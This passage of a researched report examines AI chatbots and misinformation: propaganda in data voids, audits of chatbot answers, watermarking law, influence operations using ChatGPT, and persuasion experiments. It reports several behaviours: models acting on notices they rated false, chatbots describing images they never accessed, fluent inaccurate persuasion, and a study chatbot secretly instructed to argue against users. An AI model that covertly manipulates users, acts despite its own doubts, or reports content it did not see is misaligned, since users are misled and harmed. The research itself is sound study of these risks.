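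The chatbots apparently did better than search engines because their answers handled similar sources more critically. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines listed them. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT's answer included a caveat that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its answers that failed to debunk the claim.

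The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge the narratives more often than ordinary links did, but they still debunked most of them. The combined results also hide large differences between search engines. Google produced summaries for 27 of the 30 questions, and most were right. Microsoft Bing produced summaries for fewer than half the questions, and most were wrong. DuckDuckGo was in between. The three search engines produced 62 summaries in all, and they did not answer the same set of questions.

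Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many supposed failures gave useful context. The first point is fair, since few people ask about a narrative they have never encountered, but those who do encounter one are the people at risk. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, but that doesn't show it would handle the next false story better.

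### Before the fact-check exists

Two days before NPR's results came out, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published much less favourable results from its own test. Since February 2026, its reporters had asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, shortly before publishing each article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

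Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 39 errors it lists. One listed error can also involve several models, as when Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

The subject matter was very different from NPR's. Of the 33 errors recorded before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video, such as a clip of a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT both placed in Tel Aviv. To answer correctly, a model has to work out where footage comes from or whether AI generated it, which a search for news articles may not reveal. As OpenAI pointed out, Full Fact's prompts also linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video file, which may explain some of the stranger answers. When given a link to an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described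 the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale, which suggests that neither model had accessed the picture.

OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had reached the models through interfaces meant for developers, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. For both reasons, the test is limited evidence about the consumer products. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that the chatbot consistently debunked them, but this reply is less convincing because Full Fact had by then published its articles, which a chatbot with web search could find.

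Timing probably matters a great deal. NPR's narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had fact-checked each one before the researchers collected the answers in mid-July. Full Fact asked its first questions before publishing its own fact-check. After publication, the number of errors on its list fell from 33 to six, and in five of those a model repeated an earlier error. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

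Abu-Fadel summarises research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues that fits this explanation. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so the unchecked narratives may have been harder to reject for other reasons, such as obscurity. Still, chatbots seem to be much better at finding an existing correction than at producing one.

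That also helps explain the Brennan Center's results, where chatbots rejected every well-known election conspiracy theory but made errors or cited bad sources in half their answers. DW reports that when journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked four AI assistants' answers to routine news questions, they found a significant problem in 45% and major factual errors in 20%. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

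### Whether propagandists write for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that the network "was designed to infect the AI models" by publishing huge numbers of articles for chatbots to absorb. It also reported that in May 2025 ten leading chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. Lawfare argued that what AI systems absorb and repeat is a greater threat than what they create.

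The 24% figure doesn't establish that the flooding works. It includes answers in which a chatbot declined to respond, and a chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have found it elsewhere, since such stories usually also circulate on social media. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and colleagues that attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids instead of flooding.

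Most of the evidence favours voids over sheer volume as the cause, which means propaganda should appear mainly where there is little else to find. If volume were enough, propaganda should also appear often in answers about well-covered events, because the copies would outnumber the honest reports. But the chatbots in NPR's test all got the widely reported attack on the monastery right. Wack and colleagues also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The experiment in Abu Dhabi shows that a single page can be enough when nothing competes with it.

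None of this shows what the people behind the Pravda network intended. Flooding and voids can also work together, because a network that publishes on thousands of subjects will sometimes be the only source on an obscure one. But the distinction matters because the two problems can need different remedies. A company could block known propaganda sites, but that wouldn't stop a new site from filling a void. Reliable reporting on the neglected subject would help against both flooding and voids.

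Wack and colleagues found signs that fact-checks improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so fact-checks may also have a lasting effect. Propaganda could presumably enter the same way. Researchers who test only finished answers can't easily tell whether a falsehood came from the model's training or from a live search.

### The language of the question

Chatbots' answers to the same question can differ by language because reliable reporting is scarcer in some languages than in others. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard. The failure rates, which include non-responses, were 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both German and English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. NewsGuard attributes the high rates in Russian and Chinese to state-controlled narratives and poorer sources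 in those languages.

English ranked in the middle. French and Italian speakers got better answers than English speakers, which doesn't fit NewsGuard's further conclusion that speakers of other languages are equally or more vulnerable. A language's sources therefore seem to matter more than how much text it has online, although the audit combined different kinds of failure and doesn't isolate either cause.

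State control of the media can affect chatbots' answers even when nobody has planted anything for them to find. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and a similar pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. NPR's own test was entirely in English, so its good results may not apply to other languages. The developer may also matter. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

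Other measures show less difference between languages. The public broadcasters found similar rates of problems across languages and territories. However, they asked ordinary news questions and counted faults such as missing context, which can occur even when good sources exist.

Web search can partly close the gaps by finding sources in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had sometimes found and summarised a debunking that existed only in Turkish. But search doesn't help everyone equally. When Khan and colleagues added a fact-checking step based on retrieved documents, it cut the misinformation that models wrote on request by up to 53%, but the reduction varied widely between languages and regions.

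### Voicing doubt and acting anyway

Chatbots increasingly act on what they read, by making payments or filling in forms, and a caveat late in the text does not protect users from those actions. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated doubts restrain its actions. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, such as a demand for payment or an announcement of a changed schedule, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so.

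Models often carried out the harmful action even after rating a false notice 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash did so in 27% of cases, three small Llama and Gemma models in 63% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B in 99%. The user's request was part of the reason, because removing direct requests for action reduced harmful actions, though it also reduced legitimate ones. The models had evidently learned to do what the user asked despite their own low ratings.

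Just asking the models for a rating made them safer. Without that step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, and Gemini took them in response to 48% of false notices, up from 29%. A test that first asks a model for its opinion can therefore make it look safer than it is in ordinary use, where users don't ask for one.

A simple warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it could also keep a model from completing legitimate tasks. With the warning, Gemini acted on 7% of false notices instead of 29%, but its success rate on legitimate ones fell from 89% to 48%. If 10 out of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and stop about 406 legitimate tasks.

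## Labels, watermarks and detection

A company that runs an image generator can't tell whether a picture of mail ballots will illustrate an article or support a lie, but it knows that its own software made the picture. Later viewers can learn this from a provenance label. Nobody has to judge whether the request was deceptive, so labels could cover the plausible scenes that get past refusals and filters. A label works only if it is still there when the picture reaches a viewer and a person or program checks for it.

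### Visible marks, signed records and hidden signals

Some watermarks are visible in the image or video itself. Sora's videos have a small logo that moves around the frame, and Meta has put the words "Imagined with AI" on photorealistic images from its Meta AI tool, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). Viewers need no software to see these marks, but anyone can crop them out of a picture, and free online tools remove even moving ones.

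A signed record is a block of data attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The generator's software lists facts such as the tool's name and the date, and adds a hash, a short code calculated from the picture data. It then signs the list and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the record, and if they change the record, the signature fails. But the record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture data, not in the visible image. OpenAI's images had such records in 2025, and the company warned that people can remove them "either accidentally or intentionally".

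A hidden signal is a pattern in the content itself that people don't notice but a detector can find. Google launched its version, SynthID, in 2023. Novak (2026) explains in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, and that the pattern survives cropping and ordinary photo editing. Software can also hide a similar pattern, too faint to hear, in a sound recording.

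Text has no pixels to adjust, so the signal has to be in the choice of words. In a simple version of the method, the software splits the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, using a secret key and the preceding tokens. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the tokens in one half, the "green" half, somewhat more likely. A detector with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the detector computes

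z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count exceeds the half that chance would produce. With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. With 13 out of 20, the share is the same, but z is only 1.3, and about one unmarked text in eight would score at least as high. A headline or a short post is therefore too short for a reliable test.

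Companies are starting to mark AI-generated text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

The table shows what normally happens to each kind of label as content spreads.

| Label | Screenshot | Compression | Reposting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible mark | Remains | Remains, perhaps less sharp | Remains unless somebody crops or erases it |
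| Signed record | Lost | Often lost when software saves a new file | Remains only if the platform keeps it |
| Hidden signal in pixels or sound | Usually remains in a picture | Usually remains, but heavy processing can destroy it | Usually remains |
| Hidden signal in word choice | Remains in the words | No effect | Remains unless somebody rewrites or translates the text |

A picture without an AI label may come from a camera, from a generator that doesn't add labels, or from a generator whose label was later lost. An old photograph of a real drop box, posted with a false caption about this year's election, has no AI label but still misleads. A checker that finds no label should therefore report only that, not that the picture is authentic.

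### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

People often check a suspicious clip by asking a chatbot. To test how well this works, NewsGuard's analysts made 20 Sora videos of false claims and used a free tool to remove the logo from a copy of each. They then asked three chatbots whether each version was real and whether it was AI-generated. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports how often the chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-made.

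| Chatbot | Logo removed | Logo visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Gemini both told the analysts that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. The logo didn't always prevent such errors. Grok described one marked video as a segment from a nonexistent broadcaster called "Sora News".

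All 20 videos were fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. The test shows how often chatbots miss a fake, but not how well they distinguish fakes from real footage. It also counted a refusal to answer as a failure, although a chatbot that says it can't tell isn't misleading anyone. Disclosures that the chatbot couldn't detect AI content were rare, appearing in 2.5% of tests for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok.

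The difference between the two columns is more informative, because the videos were identical except for the logo. The chatbots relied mostly on the logo and could detect little without it. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, even though the company has internal tools that can trace videos to Sora. Gemini can check for SynthID, and it recognised all five Google-made images after NewsGuard had removed their visible marks. Google had not yet announced such checks for other companies' content.

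California's AI Transparency Act has required hidden labels since August 2026, but these labels don't help chatbots identify AI-made images unless the chatbots check for them. On October 5, the Brennan Center published a test in which most chatbots still missed AI-made images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them weren't looking for the labels. One likely reason is that a chatbot's model often receives the picture without the record attached to the file, and finding a signal hidden in the picture itself requires a separate detector. Developers could have the chatbot run a label checker before it answers.

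Ahmed and Doyle found that Gemini had also dropped its visible mark by October. A hidden signal can still help someone who uploads the picture to a checker, but most people scrolling past it won't.

Chatbots can also mislead users about a picture's origin even when they have access to a detector. Novak used Google's tools to create a picture of two politicians, Ken Paxton and Donald Trump, with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini replied that Grimace had been added but that the photo of the two men was real. In January, reporters at The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini to check for SynthID in a doctored photo from the White House's X account, which showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying. They also uploaded a cropped and re-encoded copy, and an earlier version in which she wasn't crying. Gemini's answers contradicted each other, so the reporters couldn't rely on them. Showing users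 the detector's result directly would at least remove one source of error.

### What California and the EU require

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, to take effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed that to August 2, 2026, and added duties that start later for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. The act originally covered only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Another amendment, SB 1000, took effect on September 30, 2026, and extended the act to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026).

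These companies must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The label must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Companies must also provide a free tool that checks for the label, with an interface for other software. A chatbot could query the tool automatically, but the act doesn't require it to. The labelling duty doesn't cover text, so an invented story about a candidate's bribe needs no label in California.

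SB 1000 also removed an earlier duty to offer users a visible mark, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act therefore doesn't require Google to bring back the mark that Gemini dropped. Each violation costs $5,000 for every day it lasts.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. That amendment came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus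 enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that the grace period ended as planned. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU also regulates some users of these tools. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that professional users must disclose deepfakes in a way people can notice without special software, so a hidden mark isn't enough. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control. Obvious satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

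Private, non-professional use is exempt. The Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. A paid propagandist isn't exempt but has little reason to comply.

| Who | Main duty | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: makers of generative AI systems | Hide a label in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check it | August 2, 2026; September 30, 2026 for smaller systems |
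| California: platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect and display standard labels, and not knowingly remove them | January 1, 2027 |
| California: sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the labels | January 1, 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras and other recording devices | Label recordings by default on new devices | January 1, 2028 |
| EU: makers of generative AI systems | Mark text, audio, images and video so that software can detect them | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
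| EU: professional users | Disclose deepfakes and label some published text | August 2, 2026 |

### How well companies and platforms do so far

In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies with popular AI products. Seven apparently had none. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised all of the images made with its own tool. That is a demanding standard, since missing a single image means failing, but it is roughly what a user would assume a company's own detector could do.

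The situation has since improved somewhat. On October 7, Google opened a website where anyone can upload an image or video and check it for SynthID. According to Novak, the site recognises only content from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company.

Social media platforms could read labels automatically and show users the result. Meta, LinkedIn and Google committed in 2024 to helping people identify AI content, according to Indicator. Its staff uploaded hundreds of AI-made pictures and clips to YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest, LinkedIn and Instagram to test the platforms' labeling, and reported that most of the posts received no label.

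A post may lack a label because the generator never added one, the upload removed it, or the platform didn't display it. California's platform rule will address the last two causes from January 2027. Indicator ran its audit before either law's labelling duties took effect, so repeating it next year would show whether those duties work better than the promises did.

### The case for labels

Labels are most useful when the people publishing the content have no reason to remove them, as when a magazine commissions an AI illustration. If somebody later reposts the picture as news, readers can still find out where it came from. Labels can also help automated checks. In NewsGuard's test, the three chatbots' failure rates fell by between 65 and 85 percentage points when the logo was visible. The logo also seemed to make the chatbots check the underlying claims more thoroughly.

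Investigators benefit too, because they need only one intact copy. If a fake has spread through thousands of screenshots, the earliest upload may still have its signed record. The date and identifier in California's hidden labels could also help them trace a picture to the tool that made it and the time it was made.

An AFP report published by NDTV shows why it helps to know a picture's origin. Google's AI mode identified an online image as authentic when it appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP's fact-checkers tracked down the image's creator and determined that Google's own AI had generated it. Studying the picture for odd shadows might not have settled the question.

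### The case against relying on labels

Open-weight generators are the largest gap, because their users can run a version that leaves out the labelling step. People who make the fakes that matter most have the strongest reason to avoid labelled tools. California's rule for hosting sites may make versions without labelling harder to find from 2027, but it applies only to sites that knowingly offer them, and it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Google's checker can detect a picture from one of these versions only if somebody has added a mark it can read.

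Labels can also cast doubt on real pictures. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. The phrase "made or edited" is a problem because it covers both an invented event and a touched-up photograph of a real one. California's act is meant to separate them by exempting minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and colour correction.

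When a picture has no label, people may turn to tools that guess from its appearance whether it is AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five of these tools on 15 genuine news photos related to the war in Iran. Overall, the tools called the real photos AI-generated 13% of the time. ScamAI misjudged six of the 15, ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none.

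When most pictures are real, a detector that wrongly flags 13% of the real ones can flag more real pictures than fakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 war pictures are fake and the detector catches 90% of the fakes. It would flag 90 fakes and 117 real pictures.

The tools that never flagged a real photo were also the worst at finding fakes. When the analysts used AI to change what the photos showed, for example by adding a missile strike, Sightengine caught only five of the 15. Hive's result is unclear because NewsGuard reports it as both nine images and 73%, which would be 11. AI or Not caught all 15, but it also flagged 87% of the photos when the analysts had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. The five tools flagged between 27% and 93% of these lightly edited photos.

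People have already used such results to dismiss genuine footage. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a cafe after false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed him. Social media users circulated a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and caused the detector's error. Comparisons with other pictures and videos of the same cafe confirmed that the footage was real.

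## From generated content to public belief

A fake news story has no effect until somebody sees and believes it. Tests such as *JailNewsBench* and the Brennan Center's study measure whether an AI tool will produce deceptive content, which is only the first of four steps. A campaign also has to get the content in front of people (distribution), hold their interest long enough for them to take it in (attention), and convince them (belief).

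Suppose a campaign publishes N items and each reaches r people on average. A share a of those people pay attention, and a share b of the attentive ones come to believe it. Then

number of times somebody is misled = N × r × a × b.

Refusals and filters mainly reduce N. A label can lower b if viewers notice it. A chatbot that answers questions from web pages also affects r, because it passes on their content. Doubling N doubles the harm only if the other three factors stay the same. If the extra articles only divide the same readers, r falls by half and the total harm doesn't change.

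### What campaigns have made with AI

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian operators invented seven supposedly Western journalists and pitched articles under their names to online publications.

Ahmed describes the result as almost 100 fabricated news stories. OpenAI, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), described "almost 100 articles published or syndicated" under the invented bylines at roughly a dozen outlets. The count may therefore include reprints, and a false byline doesn't make everything in an article false. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare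 pitches to editors, draft internal reports and generate batches of social media comments.

The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, six or seven a month, or about one a month per invented journalist. A few people could have written that many by hand, so AI probably mattered more for quality than for volume. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted by Ahmed, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, the company credited AI with adding linguistic fluency and editorial ability as well as scale and efficiency.

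The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Those employees wrote most of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, fact-checkers and officials rebutted some of the operation's false claims.

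*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly what AI adds. The researchers studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles from other outlets nearly word for word until September 20, 2023, when it began using a language model to rewrite them. The researchers know this because the model sometimes left notes in the published text. One note credited OpenAI's GPT-3, and others mentioned instructions to take a cynical tone about the US government or to favour Republicans.

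The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as adding staff.

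To measure persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore gave the operators more articles of about the same quality.

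The study didn't measure how many people read the site's articles. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop that made the site look real. If so, most of the 2.4-fold increase was in the backdrop. A safeguard against false news would also have caught little of it, because most of the requests were to rewrite existing news with a slant.

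### Finding an audience

OpenAI's Ben Nimmo argued that AI helps campaigns with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution. "You can generate the content," he said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), but a campaign will struggle without a credible way to put that content in front of people.

The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 mostly fit that description. The Iranian operators' social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. A Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American data centres achieved "basically nothing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026). But the Iranian operators' articles could reach the audiences of the outlets that published them, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using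 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns placing false narratives in established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts.

Nobody measured how many people saw each article. A follower count is only an upper limit, since few followers see any given one. The operators also claimed successes in their internal reports, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they were writing to their bosses and had a reason to exaggerate.

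Reaching a huge audience doesn't prove that a campaign influenced it. Before the 2016 US election, 400 staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week without generative AI, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still dispute their effect.

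Chatbots can now do some of the distribution themselves. In October 2026 NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local newspapers in 19 responses, about half the total. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. Its findings show that an obscure site can reach voters who have never heard of it, without advertising or followers. They don't show that the stories were false or that AI wrote them.

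### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on belief comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

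The study tested AI against strong human persuaders. The researchers found talented amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

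| Persuader | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

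AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were inaccurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* describes related research in which arguments packed with facts were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

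So a chatbot can persuade people even when it is wrong, and they won't reliably catch the errors. But in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a study.

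### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

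One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36. (A standard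 deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The larger effect amounts to about half a point on a five-point scale.)

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday topics like work and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings.

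Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change more.

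Timing also makes the gap look larger than it is. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, twice the overall estimate but still well below 0.36. That figure is only suggestive because the researchers defined the group after the experiment.

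The group exposed to the hidden arguments was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice.

### A conversation and a post

In both experiments, the models argued for policy positions, sometimes with inaccurate claims, and the researchers measured opinions rather than belief in a particular falsehood. Neither experiment tested fake news, so we can't infer from the results how many people would believe a forged news graphic.

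*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. False posts have the advantage in reception because they reach people who never asked for them, arrive from a friend or a familiar account, and cost almost nothing to show to one more person. Chatbots do very well at acceptance because they can answer a user's specific objections one after another, while a post can't adapt to its reader and may get only a second or two of attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

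A large effect in a chat experiment needn't mean a large effect on an election, because the number of people reached also matters. In a hypothetical campaign, 1,000 people have a conversation that changes the position of 21 in every 100, while a million people see a post that changes the position of one in every 1,000. The conversations change 210 minds and the post changes 1,000. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

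### Why some researchers think AI adds little

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, and that most people see little of it. A small minority consumes most of it, usually because it suits their existing views or because they distrust mainstream sources. Those people already have plenty, so additional misinformation would mostly go unread.

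They also doubted that better fakes would matter much. Somebody who wants to mislead can put a false caption on a real photograph, and an audience that wants to believe the claim won't examine the image closely. To personalise messages, a campaign would need good data about each person and a way to reach them, and there was little evidence that tailoring political messages makes them much more persuasive.

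Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested part of this argument against the 2024 elections. They examined 78 uses of AI that *Wired* collected from around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI and concluded that a photo editor, video editor or voice impersonator could have made it for a modest sum. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes, made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election.

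Later campaigns support much of this. Before DC Weekly used AI, it was already publishing dozens of copied articles a day. In another operation of Russian origin, OpenAI found that a fake research institute had filled its website with real academic writing, sometimes under false names, and had used ChatGPT mainly for comments promoting the institute.

### Where the argument is weaker

Misinformation is already plentiful overall, but not on every subject. Guerra and colleagues' experiment showed that a single planted page can reach chatbots' answers when it fills a data void. A campaign that can cheaply write about thousands of local elections or minor medicines, in dozens of languages, will sometimes be the only source. In a small example of this wider coverage, DC Weekly wrote about a broader range of topics after it adopted AI.

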